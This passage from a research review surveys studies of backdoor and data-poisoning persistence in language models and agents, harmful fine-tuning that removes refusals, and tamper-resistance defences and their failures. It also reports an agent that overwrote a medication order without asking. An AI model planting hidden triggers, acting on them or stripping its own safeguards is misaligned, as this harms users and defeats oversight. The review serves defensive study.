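Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) examined the decay more closely in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. They used Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion weights and published checkpoints from throughout pretraining, and taught it to switch from English to German after a trigger. Five batches of poisoned text, about 1,000 steps before the end of pretraining, were enough to establish the behaviour. The researchers then completed pretraining on clean text.

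The behaviour rate fell roughly with the logarithm of the number of clean steps, so going from 100 steps to 1,000 would remove only about as much as going from 10 to 100. The backdoor still partly worked at the end, after about a million clean sequences.

At first, the poisoned model also switched to German after some strings that only resembled the trigger. Clean training soon stopped this, but the response to the real trigger faded slowly, so for a time the backdoor became more precise and harder to discover by accident.

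In another Pythia experiment, three ways of mixing poisoned and clean text all produced a behaviour rate close to 100%, but the backdoors then faded at different speeds. One backdoor's rate fell faster than another's at first but was higher after 3,000 clean steps. Counting steps to a threshold could therefore rank either one as more persistent, depending on the threshold. Souly and colleagues do not conclude which method makes backdoors most durable, because they tested only three.

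In the study's best-known result, 250 poisoned documents were enough to plant a backdoor in any of the models pretrained from scratch, which ranged from 600 million to 13 billion weights. The largest model was trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. If clean steps quickly undid the effect of each poisoned document, more clean text between the poisoned documents should have made the attack harder. Changing the amount of clean text for a model of fixed size also made little difference, so the result is probably not just due to larger models learning more from each document.

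#### Fine-tuning on harmless and on corrective data

Souly and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B to comply with harmful requests only when they came with a trigger, then continued training on harmless examples. After 100,000 harmless examples, the rate of the backdoor behaviour was close to zero, regardless of how many poisoned examples the model had seen. At the stated batch size of 32, this is about 3,100 steps, although a caption in the paper gives 32,000.

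The Llama run used the same learning rate as the SFT of the coding agents, 0.00005, and, if the lower figure is correct, nearly the same number of steps. The coding backdoors survived at 7% to 20%. The Llama run used four times as many examples per step, which may explain part of the difference, but the behaviours and the data also differed.

Data that addressed the behaviour worked much faster. For the language-switching backdoor, the researchers wrote examples without the trigger in which a question in German receives an answer in English, to train the model against answering in German. In GPT-3.5 Turbo, 50 to 100 of these examples reduced the behaviour rate substantially, and 100 brought it below 30%. At a batch size of one, this is at most 100 steps. In Pythia, 250 steps on such examples brought the rate nearly to zero, whether or not the model had already received 813 steps of ordinary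 instruction training.

Gradient overlap is one simple explanation. A model can learn to avoid German in general, which weakens the triggered response even if the trigger never appears in training. Training on harmless questions with harmless answers does much less to change that response. However, the GPT-3.5 backdoor was trained through OpenAI's fine-tuning service, which may use LoRA, so it may have been fragile from the start.

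In the same experiments, learning rate affected how many poisoned examples it took to insert a backdoor. GPT-3.5 Turbo needed 20 to pass a behaviour rate of 80% at the highest learning rate tested, and 90 at a learning rate 16 times lower. Insertion therefore slowed by less than the learning rate fell, whereas removal in the experiments on prompted behaviours and sleeper agents often slowed by more. The tasks are too different to tell whether insertion is generally less sensitive to learning rate than removal.

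### Backdoors planted during pretraining

An attacker who can publish text on the web may be able to plant a backdoor in a model's pretraining data. In *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024) were the first to test whether such a backdoor survives the post-training that turns a model into a chatbot. They pretrained models with 600 million to 7 billion weights on 100 billion tokens, of which 0.1% were poisoned. They then applied SFT and direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of answers to favour the better one.

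Three of the four planted behaviours survived post-training: producing gibberish after a trigger, repeating the model's private instructions after a trigger, and preferring certain products or false facts without any trigger. This was a modest standard, because any measurable difference from an unpoisoned model counted as survival. After post-training, the models produced gibberish on up to 100% of triggered prompts, and a clear effect remained even when only 0.001% of the pretraining tokens were poisoned.

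The fourth behaviour, complying with harmful requests after a trigger, did not measurably survive. The post-training data included safe answers to harmful requests, which directly opposed this behaviour. The trigger still had some effect, because the poisoned models often responded to it with incoherent text. Zhang and colleagues suggest that their models may have been too weak to write a coherent harmful answer.

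#### The step from chatbots to agents

In a follow-up, *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) pretrained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion weights and turned them into agents that run commands on a computer. The planted behaviour was to download and run a program from an attacker's website. Post-training consisted of clean SFT, then DPO, then RL.

When the trigger was text that occurs naturally in an agent's work, the backdoor in the 4B model worked on 92.0% of prompts after SFT, 91.3% after DPO and 92.7% after RL. When the trigger was a rare string, it worked on only 13.1%, 13.8% and 10.5%. RL again made little difference, this time to a backdoor that still worked on most prompts when RL began.

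These percentages are the share of prompts for which at least one of 32 sampled answers contained the malicious command. An average rate of only about 8% per answer could produce 92.7% by this measure. The measure is reasonable for an attacker who needs to succeed only once, but the result is not directly comparable with the 20% that Zhan and colleagues found from single answers.

Straight after pretraining, the backdoor rarely worked because the model had not yet learned the format in which agents receive requests. Clean SFT taught it that format and, unexpectedly, made the backdoor work. A developer who tested only the base model could therefore wrongly conclude that it had no backdoor.

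#### Conflicting results on size and on preference training

Hu and colleagues found that larger models retained the backdoor more strongly. With the natural trigger, the success rate after RL was 13.1% in the smallest model, 51.9% in the middle one and 92.7% in the largest. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) reports the opposite trend for a planted preference between two named entities. After clean SFT, a model with 65 million weights retained about 40% of the poison's effect, while models with 709 million and 1.3 billion weights retained less than 15%.

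One study measures a small shift in preference, which has no trigger and appears in the ordinary answers that SFT can change. The other measures a triggered command, which requires the model to connect a rare input with a specific action. Larger models may be better both at learning that connection and at adopting new answers from SFT. The model sizes in the two studies overlap only between 0.6 and 1.3 billion weights, and neither trend is a safe guide to much larger models.

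The results on DPO are easier to reconcile. In *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026), clean DPO switched off a backdoor that the researchers had planted among a model's refusal examples during SFT. The DPO data came from HH-RLHF, a public collection of human preferences about helpful and harmless answers. Hu and colleagues also ran DPO on safety preferences from HH-RLHF, but this left their command-running backdoor untouched. Preferences about harmful requests bear directly on a backdoor in refusals but have little to do with shell commands. The backdoors also entered at different stages, so the match between data and behaviour may not fully explain the difference.

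### Displacing one backdoor with another

Training on ordinary tasks may disturb a backdoor less than training that installs a competing behaviour. *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* (Huang, Puri and colleagues, 2026) tested a defence based on this idea. The defender, who does not know the hidden backdoor, installs a second one with a trigger and response of their own choosing, hoping it will overwrite the first. The experiments used Qwen3-8B in a simulated office, bank and home. Installing the first backdoor took four passes over the data, or about 3,400 to 3,900 steps at a batch size of two, and installing the second took two passes.

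In 15 of the 115 experiments, the second backdoor did not take hold. In the other 100, it erased the first one 56 times, partly weakened it 10 times and left it working 15 times. In the remaining 19, the model still recognised the old trigger but no longer carried out the old action. In 8 of these, the old trigger usually set off the new backdoor's action instead. Testing only for the original action would have made such a model appear clean.

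When both triggers were of the same type, such as two locations or two languages, the first backdoor never survived intact. The training examples may exaggerate this effect, because they taught the model to write a fixed phrase when a trigger appeared. Triggers of the same type shared a phrase, so the second training could easily attach a new action to it. Huang and colleagues found no other reliable predictor of whether a backdoor survived. They compared types of trigger, kinds of task, and LoRA with full-weight fine-tuning, but did not vary the learning rate.

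The source of the training examples may matter more. The researchers took the five most persistent backdoors in one group of tasks, which had survived at rates of 54% to 77%, and installed them again using examples written by a different model. The new versions also began at 100%, but the second training erased four of the five, so backdoors with equal starting rates again differed in durability. However, because the researchers chose the five for their persistence, some might have done worse in a repeat even with the original examples.

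Backdoors were harder to displace when the attacker had installed two, three or four together. Across 78 combinations of an old backdoor and a new one, the new training erased the old one in 28 (about 36%). Most of the additional backdoors that survived were weakened or redirected. The researchers suggest that backdoors installed together reinforce one another, but many of the 78 combinations share a model, so they are not independent tests.

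Removing one of these backdoors directly was more effective. When the defender knew one trigger and trained the model to respond to it normally, 52 of 60 measurements of the other backdoors in the same models fell below 5%. The adversarial training in Sleeper Agents did not achieve this, but it never included a real trigger. The backdoors here were also alike in that the model announced it had detected a trigger before acting, so learning to ignore one trigger may have made the others easier to ignore.

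A model could still carry traces of the trigger when its behaviour rate was low. In one model that had stopped transferring money to an attacker, the researchers examined which words each layer's activity made more likely. Words related to the trigger still appeared in the middle layers, although the words of a normal answer dominated the final ones. The researchers did not train the model further to see whether the transfers would return.

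## Timed tests of how fast safety training is undone

Undoing a model's refusals is more direct than removing a backdoor with an unknown trigger, because the training data can target the refusals themselves.

### Ten examples and the first few tokens

In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (2023), Qi and colleagues attacked GPT-3.5 Turbo's safety training by fine-tuning the model on ten examples. They also reported that harmless data could weaken safety training. Ten examples allow at most ten steps per epoch, so five epochs would take at most 50 steps.

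Qi and a different group of colleagues later offered an explanation in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (2025). They compared safety-trained models with their base models at each position in an answer. The usual measure of the difference at position t is the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

D_t = Σ p_safe(v) × log(p_safe(v) / p_base(v)),

where the sum runs over every possible next token v. It is zero when the two models make identical predictions. Almost all of the divergence fell in the first few tokens, where a refusal such as "I can't help with that" begins.

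Fine-tuning can bring back harmful answers by changing the model's predictions for the first few tokens. The rest of the answer needs little training because the safety-trained model still predicts later tokens much as its base model did. Jain and colleagues found something similar in their small models, where fine-tuning added a thin wrapper around an existing capability.

*When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (2026) attributes the shallowness of safety training to a model's tendency to continue in line with the text so far. Once an answer opens with a refusal, the rest usually follows, so training does little to change later predictions. The same tendency makes a model likely to keep complying with a harmful request once its answer has begun to comply.

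*Beyond Surface Alignment* (2025) tested this on 100 harmful requests by starting the answers with harmful text of increasing length, and concluded that safety training had left later positions in the answer poorly protected. Models can be trained to break off partway through a harmful answer and refuse, but according to *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025), refusals collapse again when the harmful opening is longer than those covered in training.

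Changing the answer format can change where in the response the safety behaviour occurs. In *ShallowDefend* (2026), the model assesses the request, commits to a decision, and then replies. The divergence between the versions with and without safety training spreads across the assessment and peaks near the decision, so safety training does not have to be shallow.

Deeper safety behaviour does not necessarily take more steps to undo. Reversing it may require changes at more positions, but supervised fine-tuning supplies a target at every position, so each step provides more of the relevant training signal.

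### Harmful fine-tuning at five learning rates

The fullest set of step counts comes from Rosati and colleagues, who applied full-weight fine-tuning to Llama-3.1-8B with six harmful examples per step. Every ten steps, they had the model answer 64 test questions and used a classifier to judge the answers. They stopped a run when more than 60% of the answers were harmful or when the model's perplexity had doubled. Without an added defence, the model reached the harmfulness threshold at every learning rate:

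| Peak learning rate | Steps to threshold | Peak rate × steps | Learning rate summed over the steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.000001 | 293 | 0.00029 | 0.00022 |
| 0.000005 | 96 | 0.00048 | 0.00023 |
| 0.000008 | 76 | 0.00061 | 0.00023 |
| 0.00001 | 63 | 0.00063 | 0.00020 |
| 0.00003 | 40 | 0.00120 | 0.00024 |

Each step count is an average of three runs. The tests came ten steps apart, so an average of 96 could come from runs that stopped at 90, 100 and 100 steps.

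Chance also makes the counts slightly too low. A model that gives harmful answers half the time would exceed 60% on about one in twenty 64-question tests, and repeated testing gives it several opportunities to do so.

#### Why the plain product is misleading

Across the table, the peak learning rate rises thirtyfold but the number of steps falls only about sevenfold, so their product rises about fourfold. Taken at face value, this means that much of the weights' extra movement at a high learning rate does not help remove the behaviour.

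The learning-rate schedule offers a simpler explanation. In these experiments, the rate rises steadily from near zero during a warm-up covering the first 10% of the run, then declines. One pass over 6,000 examples at six per step takes 1,000 steps, so the warm-up lasts 100. The runs that took 96, 76, 63 and 40 steps all ended during the warm-up, so none reached its listed learning rate, and the 40-step run got to only 40% of it.

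During a warm-up of w steps, the learning rate at step t is η × t / w, where η is the peak rate. Adding up the rates over the first t steps gives approximately

sum = η × t² / (2w).

For 40 steps at a peak rate of 0.00003, the sum is 0.00024. The sum for the 293-step run, which includes the whole warm-up and part of the decline, is 0.00022. All five sums lie between 0.00020 and 0.00024, which is as close as we could expect from tests ten steps apart.

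The length of the warm-up is slightly uncertain because some runs in the same set of experiments lasted 2,597 steps instead of 1,000. If every run followed the longer schedule, the warm-up would take about 260 steps. The four faster runs would still have needed similar amounts, 0.00008 to 0.00009, but the slowest would have needed almost twice as much.

The summed learning rate predicts the number of steps well on either schedule when the peak rate is at least 0.000005. This matches the rule Luo and colleagues found for suppression in their small models, where the number of steps was inversely proportional to the learning rate.

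The rule does not hold everywhere. When Rosati and colleagues trained OpenAI's 20-billion-parameter model GPT-OSS with LoRA, reaching the threshold took 580 steps at a learning rate of 0.0001, 236 at 0.0005 and 193 at 0.001. A tenfold higher rate cut the steps only threefold, so the summed learning rate rose by a factor of about 1.7 to 3.4, depending on the length of the warm-up. Larger steps may overshoot and partly cancel one another, and so achieve less for the same summed learning rate.

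### Why backdoor removal follows a different rule

When the Llama sleeper agents were trained to talk like pirates, cutting the learning rate to a third raised the number of steps needed to remove the backdoor more than tenfold. *Sleeper Agent Backdoor Results Are Messy* reports more generally that higher learning rates remove backdoors better, even when the learning rate multiplied by the number of steps is the same.

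A warm-up cannot explain this result, because accounting for one would make the difference larger. The successful runs at the higher rate took fewer than 32 steps. If some of those steps were warm-up, their summed learning rate was even smaller than the number of steps multiplied by the full rate, while the slower runs had far more time to reach their full rate.

The training data are a more likely cause. Harmful fine-tuning trains the model on the behaviour that the test measures, so many small steps can have the same effect as a few large ones. Pirate training never includes the trigger, so at a low learning rate the model may learn to talk like a pirate with little change to its triggered response. Once the model fits the pirate data, the gradients shrink and further steps have little effect on the backdoor. Large steps may disable the backdoor by disrupting the model more than learning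 the pirate data requires.

Step counts in the GPT-OSS runs and the main pirate runs responded to the learning rate in opposite ways even though both used LoRA, so the difference between full-weight fine-tuning and LoRA does not explain the contrast. A model with a backdoor can already answer normally, so the fact that harmful fine-tuning restores something the model could already do is not enough to explain the contrast either.

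A better test would take one backdoored model and remove the behaviour with and without the trigger in the fine-tuning data, using the same set of learning rates for each. If the explanation based on the data is right, the number of steps should be inversely proportional to the learning rate when the trigger is present, and should rise more steeply as the learning rate falls when the trigger is absent.

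### How quickly removed knowledge returns

Some safety methods try to remove dangerous knowledge as well as the willingness to share it. Rosati and colleagues tested how quickly such knowledge returns when a model is trained on multiple-choice questions about hazardous biology. The methods they tested included ELM, which trains a model to respond as if it did not know the subject; RMU, which disrupts the model's internal representations of the subject; and TAR, which trains the model against simulated fine-tuning attacks.

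The table gives the number of steps needed to reach 60% on held-out questions. "Over 510" means the average score was still below 60% when the runs ended.

| Model | Score at the start | Rate 0.000001 | 0.000005 | 0.000008 | 0.00001 | 0.00003 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, unaltered | 48% | 93 | 30 | 20 | 20 | 10 |
| ELM | 20% | 120 | 33 | 30 | 23 | 20 |
| RMU | 26% | over 510 | 40 | 33 | 30 | 23 |
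| TAR | 29% | over 510 | 126 | 76 | 66 | 66 |
| Filtered pretraining data, different base model | 41% | – | – | – | over 510 | 126 |

At the four higher learning rates, models treated with ELM or RMU took only slightly more steps than the unaltered model. At the highest rate they took 10 to 13 more, which is about the interval between tests. Counts this small also vary between sets of runs; ELM averaged 20 steps at that rate in one set and 33 in a second.

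The 60% threshold is higher than the original model's score. Before any knowledge removal, the related Llama-3-8B-Instruct scored 51% on these questions. A model that reaches 60% has therefore both recovered what it lost and learned something new, and the counts do not separate the two.

#### TAR at low and high learning rates

Tamirisa and colleagues introduced TAR in 2024 and reported that its safeguards withstood thousands of steps of fine-tuning. TAR looks durable at the lowest learning rate in the table, where its score rose only from 29% to 31% in 510 steps. At five times that rate, the score passed 60% after about 126 steps.

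The run at the lowest learning rate seems to have ended too soon. At the three middle rates, TAR reached the threshold once the learning rate summed over all steps was 0.0004 to 0.0005. The 510 steps at the lowest rate add up to only about 0.00026. TAR still lasted several times as long as the unaltered model at every rate, but resisting for dozens of steps is much weaker protection than resisting for thousands.

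RMU does not follow this pattern. A sum of less than 0.0001 was enough at the middle rates, but more than twice that was not enough at the lowest. Rounding may be part of the reason, because computers store weights with limited precision and can lose very small updates. Rosati and colleagues report that no model reached the threshold within 510 steps at rates below 0.000001. But the unaltered model and the one treated with ELM both learned at exactly 0.000001, so something about RMU must also have slowed the return.

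According to a review by Casper and colleagues, cited in *TamperBench*, papers on defences often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of fine-tuning steps, but independent testers find that the best defences resist only several hundred.

#### The model trained on filtered data

The last row of the table is not directly comparable with the others. It describes a model with 6.9 billion weights that was trained from scratch on data without the hazardous material, so it does not share Llama's weights or training history. Even the version trained on unfiltered data learns effectively only at learning rates of 0.00001 and above. The difference between 126 steps for this model and 10 for Llama is therefore weak evidence about the effect of filtering.

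*Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (Rosati, Carbo and colleagues, 2026) compares the filtered model with its unfiltered counterpart by counting the updates of plain stochastic gradient descent each needed to reach 60% on the training questions. The filtered model took a median of 150 updates and the unfiltered one 125. The gap was larger on held-out questions, where the filtered model scored 45% after 293 updates and the unfiltered one 60%.

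They also show that the order can reverse when different weights implement the same function. Two models can give identical answers to every question and still need different numbers of steps to learn the same material. A step count therefore depends on the model's knowledge, how its weights store that knowledge, and the optimiser, so it isn't enough by itself to determine how much knowledge the filtering removed.

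### Defences that make training diverge

A defender could try to use this dependence on the weights. SpecDef, a method Rosati and colleagues designed to raise curvature, barely changes the model's answers but makes the model very hard to train.

Each weight matrix in a neural network stretches its input by different amounts in different directions, and these amounts are called singular values. SpecDef multiplies the 25 largest singular values in each of five randomly chosen layers by a large factor, then compensates elsewhere so that the model still computes the same function. Even at extreme factors, scores on four standard capability tests changed by at most one percentage point.

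The larger singular values raise the curvature of the loss, which lowers the highest learning rate at which training is stable. If the singular values are increased enough, that limit falls below the smallest rate at which updates have a useful effect. An attacker who uses a normal rate then breaks the model, while a rate low enough to avoid this teaches the model almost nothing.

With SpecDef at a factor of 10,000, every relearning run in the main comparison diverged by the first test at step 10. The model's score remained around 20%, so the knowledge had not returned. Because these runs have the lowest step counts in the comparison, a ranking by steps alone would put SpecDef last even though it succeeded.

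Harmful fine-tuning was harder to block. A factor of 10,000 made only some runs diverge at most learning rates, and it took a factor of a million to make all of them diverge at every rate. Too small a factor can help the attacker, since higher curvature produces larger gradients and can speed up learning until training becomes unstable. With a factor of 1,000 and the lowest learning rate, the runs ended after 33 steps on average instead of 293, and not all of them ended because the model broke. The harmfulness classifier sometimes mistakes garbled text for a harmful answer, so its scores are unreliable once a model starts to diverge.

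Three optimisers designed to cope better with curvature did not overcome SpecDef when the factor was large enough. But the defence also blocks harmless adaptation, which is one of the main reasons to release a model's weights. Rosati and colleagues also prove that a capable enough attacker can restore fast training against any defence of this general kind, though this requires training a larger model.

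### How the test determines the durability claim

*On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Qi, Wei and colleagues, 2024) had already questioned the durability claims made for TAR and RepNoise (a defence that pushes the model's internal activity on harmful text towards random noise). According to Zloczower and colleagues' summary of the results, changes to the random seed, training software, learning-rate schedule, prompt format or data were enough to overturn the original conclusions, so the defences could fail without an attack designed to defeat them.

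The harmful fine-tuning runs by Rosati and colleagues show how much the learning rate alone can matter:

| Peak learning rate | No added defence | TAR | RepNoise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.000001 | 293 | over 2,597 | over 2,597 |
| 0.000005 | 96 | 103 | 216 |
| 0.000008 | 76 | 76 | 143 |
| 0.00001 | 63 | 76 | 130 |
| 0.00003 | 40 | 46 | 63 |

TAR appears to multiply the number of steps by at least nine at the lowest rate, but it adds at most 13 steps at the other four. Even at the lowest rate it had nearly failed by the end, when 58% of its answers were harmful, just short of the threshold. RepNoise performed better. Only 10% of its answers were harmful at the lowest rate, and at the middle rates it took about twice as many steps to undo as the undefended model. The developers of the defences may have started from a slightly different version of Llama, so small differences between the columns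 mean little.

#### Training for longer

Zloczower and colleagues kept the attack the same and ran it for longer. They applied six defences to four models with 7 or 8 billion weights, then trained each defended model with LoRA at three learning rates. Each of the 72 runs lasted 3,375 steps, with eight examples per step.

Every defended model was more harmful after the attack than before it, by an average of 0.37 on a scale from 0 to 1. On Llama-3.1 at the highest learning rate, the six defended models ended with harmfulness scores between 0.515 and 0.527, while the undefended model ended at 0.528. In most runs, harmfulness rose within the first epoch, about as early in training as in the undefended model.

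Counting any increase in harmfulness is a weak criterion, since the smallest increase was only 0.02. The VAA defence kept Zephyr's harmfulness score at or below 0.07 in every test. But the defended model started with a capability score of 0.43, compared with 0.66 for the undefended one, so the protection came with a large loss of capability. When Qwen3-8B with the same defence was attacked at the highest rate, its capability fell from 0.46 to 0.26 as its harmfulness rose.

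Each combination of model, defence and learning rate had only one run. The warm-up lasted 337 steps, so an attacker with a shorter schedule would need fewer steps than the early checkpoints suggest. Both this study and Rosati and colleagues' are therefore better evidence of the order in which defences fail than of the minimum number of steps needed to defeat them.

Zloczower and colleagues attribute the failures to defences being designed for limited attacks. Many are trained to withstand small changes to the weights or a short simulated attack, and nothing maintains the protection once an attacker has moved the weights further. The researchers recommend tracking attack success as the number of steps grows, because few real attackers could run 100 steps but not 1,000.

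#### Searching for the strongest attack

*TamperBench* chooses settings by searching over them. It covers 21 models and nine kinds of tampering, with 40 trials for each combination. For each combination, it reports the highest harmfulness score among trials in which the model's MMLU-Pro score fell by no more than 10%. All 21 models, including five with added defences, scored above 0.74 out of 1 under at least one attack.

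TAR reduced the worst result by 0.12 compared with the undefended Llama-3-8B-Instruct. But before any attack, the TAR model scored only 0.18 on MMLU-Pro, while the undefended model scored about 0.45. Measuring the attacker's loss of capability from this lower score makes the defence look better than measuring it from the original model's score.

The toolkit's developers also tested two defences against a weaker attack, with at most 64 steps and only 2% harmful data. Once tuned for this attack, the defence Booster reduced harmfulness on Qwen3-8B from 0.56 to 0.07. Under the full attack, harmfulness was at least 0.82 with every version of both defences. The full attack allowed more training and a larger share of harmful data, so it is unclear which change defeated the defences.

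Larger models were no more resistant. After LoRA fine-tuning on 64 harmful examples, Qwen3-32B had a harmfulness score of 0.86 and Llama-3-70B-Instruct had 0.93, compared with 0.81 and 0.83 for their 8-billion-parameter versions. These tests used fewer trials and fewer kinds of attack than the main comparison. They also measured the worst outcome of a search, so they do not show whether larger models take more steps to reach a given threshold.

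### The strength of the original safety training

If undoing refusals resembles the one-parameter example, more thorough safety training should make it slower. Ham, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Safety-Aligned Weights Are Not Enough*, gave Llama3-8B different amounts of safety training and then fine-tuned it on 1,000 examples from a simulated customer. They varied the share of harmful examples in the customer's data and measured a harmful score, for which lower is better:

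| Safety examples | No harmful data | 10% harmful | 30% harmful | 50% harmful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 5 | 48 | 78 | 80 |
| 5,000 | 3 | 23 | 62 | 71 |
| 10,000 | 2 | 16 | 57 | 71 |

Using ten times as much safety data cut the score from 48 to 16 when a tenth of the customer's data was harmful, but only from 80 to 71 when half of it was. In the second case, the last 5,000 safety examples made no difference.

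More safety training might still have delayed the change in the second case. The researchers measured the score after a fixed amount of fine-tuning, and by then even a well-established behaviour could have passed any reasonable threshold for removal. Testing checkpoints during the run would show whether the behaviour took more steps to remove after the additional safety training.

Ham and colleagues also measured the cosine similarity between the gradients of the customer's data and those of the safety data. It ranges from −1 for opposite directions to 1 for the same direction. In the model with 1,000 safety examples, the average similarity fell only from 0.57 to 0.53 as the share of harmful data rose from zero to half, while the harmful score rose from 5 to 80. The average was therefore a poor predictor of the damage. The gradients may still strongly oppose each other in a small part of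 the network, such as the few sensitive directions that Springer and colleagues link to refusals.

Safety behaviour added as a small, late update can be especially fragile. In *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026), researchers took a model whose refusals had been removed and made it safer again using probes, simple classifiers that read its internal activity. Training the model with LoRA for 75 steps on 400 conversations then removed the restored safety, even when all the conversations were harmless.

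They suggest, but did not test, that the new safety behaviour came from a small LoRA update to a model that would otherwise comply, and that further fine-tuning overrode this update. This would fit Redwood Research's finding that backdoors installed with LoRA are, on average, easier to remove than those installed with full-weight training.

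## Safety behaviour under later training for other aims

Most people who fine-tune a safety-trained model want it to learn a subject, a style or a task, and they include no harmful examples, so any change in safety is a side effect. The change can be large after a hundred harmless examples, but agents have kept most of their cautious behaviour through several hundred steps of training for something else.

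### New answers and the model's own answers

Fraser and colleagues tested whether the damage comes from what the model learns or from fine-tuning itself. They used LoRA to train a Llama model with 1 billion weights and a Mistral model with 7 billion on Alpaca and on Dolly, a similar public dataset. The versions they used contained no safety-related questions. After training, they gave each model 440 unsafe requests and counted how many it fulfilled. Training on either dataset made both models substantially more harmful, and their harmfulness stayed high or kept rising over five epochs, or about 1,140 steps.

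The researchers then kept the questions but replaced the answers with ones the Llama model had written itself. Training on these raised harmfulness far less. With the Dolly questions, the model became safer after one epoch and ended only slightly less safe than it began. The training settings were the same, so how new the answers are to the model matters more than the weight updates themselves.

A short calculation shows why a model's own answers have so little effect. Let p(y | x) be the probability that the model gives answer y to question x. SFT on that answer follows the gradient of log p(y | x). If the answers come from the model's own probabilities, the average of this gradient is

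Σ p(y | x) × ∇ log p(y | x) = Σ ∇ p(y | x) = ∇ 1 = 0,

because the probabilities of all possible answers add up to one. At the start of training, the updates therefore have no consistent direction. This holds exactly only for fresh answers sampled without any adjustment. A fixed set of answers, repeated for five epochs, has peculiarities that the model can memorise, which may be why safety slipped a little by the end.

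The training answers have to come from the current model. De la Fuente and Conmy's safer Qwen3-32B lost most of its improvement when it was trained on answers from the base model, which differed from the safer model's own because the base model hadn't had the safety training.

Fine-tuning on harmless data can affect safety behaviour within a few steps. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, an OpenAI study, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-4o on harmless answers written by people. After 5 to 10 steps, the model had become mildly incoherent and gave some misaligned answers.

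### Which harmless examples do the damage

Some harmless examples weaken refusals more than others. In 2024, Luxi He, Mengzhou Xia and Peter Henderson selected 100 harmless examples whose gradients resembled those of harmful answers and differed from those of refusals. After training on these, a model complied with more than 70% of harmful requests, compared with 13% after training on 100 random examples. Many of the selected examples were lists or mathematics questions.

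Reddy, Abbas and colleagues (2026), in *Follow the Gradient*, extended this idea to Tulu 3, a post-training dataset of 939,343 examples. They computed a compressed gradient for each example, using only the last four blocks of the network to save time, and compared it with the gradients of unsafe answers. They then removed the 20% of examples that matched most closely. An automated jailbreak succeeded up to 22% less often against Qwen, Llama and Olmo models trained on the rest. Removing examples that a language model had judged unsafe worked less well, as one would expect if the dangerous examples look harmless. The removed data included failed tool calls, arithmetic word problems and plain coding tasks.

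Filtering of this kind reduces the damage but doesn't prevent it. *When Safety Routing Breaks* selected the 100 harmless examples whose gradients conflicted least with safety. Full-weight fine-tuning on them did less harm than fine-tuning on 100 random examples, but the models still complied with more than 52% of harmful requests. *DataShield* (2026) attributes the loss of safety to the combined effect of all the training examples. It found that models could still recognise harmful prompts after harmless fine-tuning but had become more compliant in general.

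#### Answering what the model would have refused

*Safety Offset Learning* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) offers an explanation of why fine-tuning on some harmless examples can make a model less safe. A safety-trained model sometimes refuses a harmless request because it resembles a harmful one. Fine-tuning on an answer to that request trains the model to answer where it would have refused, as harmful fine-tuning does. The model can then start answering requests that it should refuse.

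One study found that later training removes much of a model's refusal behaviour only when the model initially refuses many of the training prompts and has no narrow rule by which it can fit the answers while leaving its other refusals alone. In one comparison, a Llama model with 8 billion parameters initially refused 91% of the prompts in one dataset and 94% in another. After 300 steps, the model trained on the first dataset complied with 69% of harmful requests, while the model trained on the second complied with only 5%, because it could fit the second dataset's answers with such a rule.

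When the narrow rule was unavailable, harmfulness after 250 steps rose with the share of prompts that the model initially refused. Across four datasets with identical answers, that share rose from 6% to 88%, and harmfulness rose from 1.07 to 2.03 on a scale from 1 to 5. Each result comes from a single training run, so only the large differences are reliable.

Here too, the conclusion can depend on when the model is tested. One dataset that offered a narrow rule made a smaller Llama model comply with harmful requests early in training, but most of this effect had disappeared by step 300.

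Ordinary Alpaca data hardly raised harmfulness in these experiments, but 100 Alpaca examples seriously damaged safety in *When Safety Routing Breaks*. The two studies used different harmful requests and different versions of Alpaca, and only the second trained all the weights. Any claim that harmless fine-tuning breaks safety within a given number of steps therefore applies only to a particular set-up.

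### Agents trained for safety and then for helpfulness

*Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents* (Plaut, 2026) reports experiments in which most of the safety training survived later training for helpfulness. Plaut used ToolEmu, a set of 144 tasks in which a language model acts as an agent. A second model simulates the result of each tool call, and a third scores the finished transcript from 0 to 3 for safety and separately for helpfulness.

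In one task, the agent is told to raise a patient's dose of a diabetes drug, but not by how much. Qwen 2.5 7B guessed a dose and overwrote an existing order, scoring 1 for safety and 3 for helpfulness. After safety training, it asked the user for the dose and scored 3 for safety and 2 for helpfulness.

All four models in Plaut's study, with 7 to 14 billion parameters, scored poorly on safety from the start, even though their developers had given them safety training. They tended to act at the first opportunity instead of gathering information. Plaut had expected them to start out safe and become unsafe during helpfulness training. Because of the low initial scores, Plaut trained them for safety first and then for helpfulness.

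Both stages used DPO. The preference pairs came from 3,888 transcripts by 27 models, and the two transcripts in a pair differed by at least two points on the score the stage was meant to improve. Each stage trained a LoRA for one epoch at a learning rate of 0.00005, with eight pairs per step. Plaut trained on half the tasks and tested on the other half. If the training tasks supplied half the pairs, each stage lasted about 630 to 840 steps.

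#### How much of the safety survived

Plaut measures the surviving share of the safety gain as

persistence = (Safety(S,H) − Safety(H)) / (Safety(S) − Safety(H)).

Here Safety(S) is the average safety score after safety training alone, Safety(H) is the score after helpfulness training alone, and Safety(S,H) is the score after safety training followed by helpfulness training. The result is 1 if the second stage leaves safety unchanged, and 0 if the model ends up no safer than one that never had the safety training. Swapping safety and helpfulness gives a measure of how well helpfulness persists under later safety training.

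The table gives both as percentages. The parameter β sets how strongly DPO keeps the model close to how it behaved at the start of the stage, and a lower value allows more change.

| Model | Safety kept, β = 0.05 | Safety kept, β = 0.1 | Helpfulness kept, β = 0.05 | Helpfulness kept, β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 93% | 89% | −10% | −21% |
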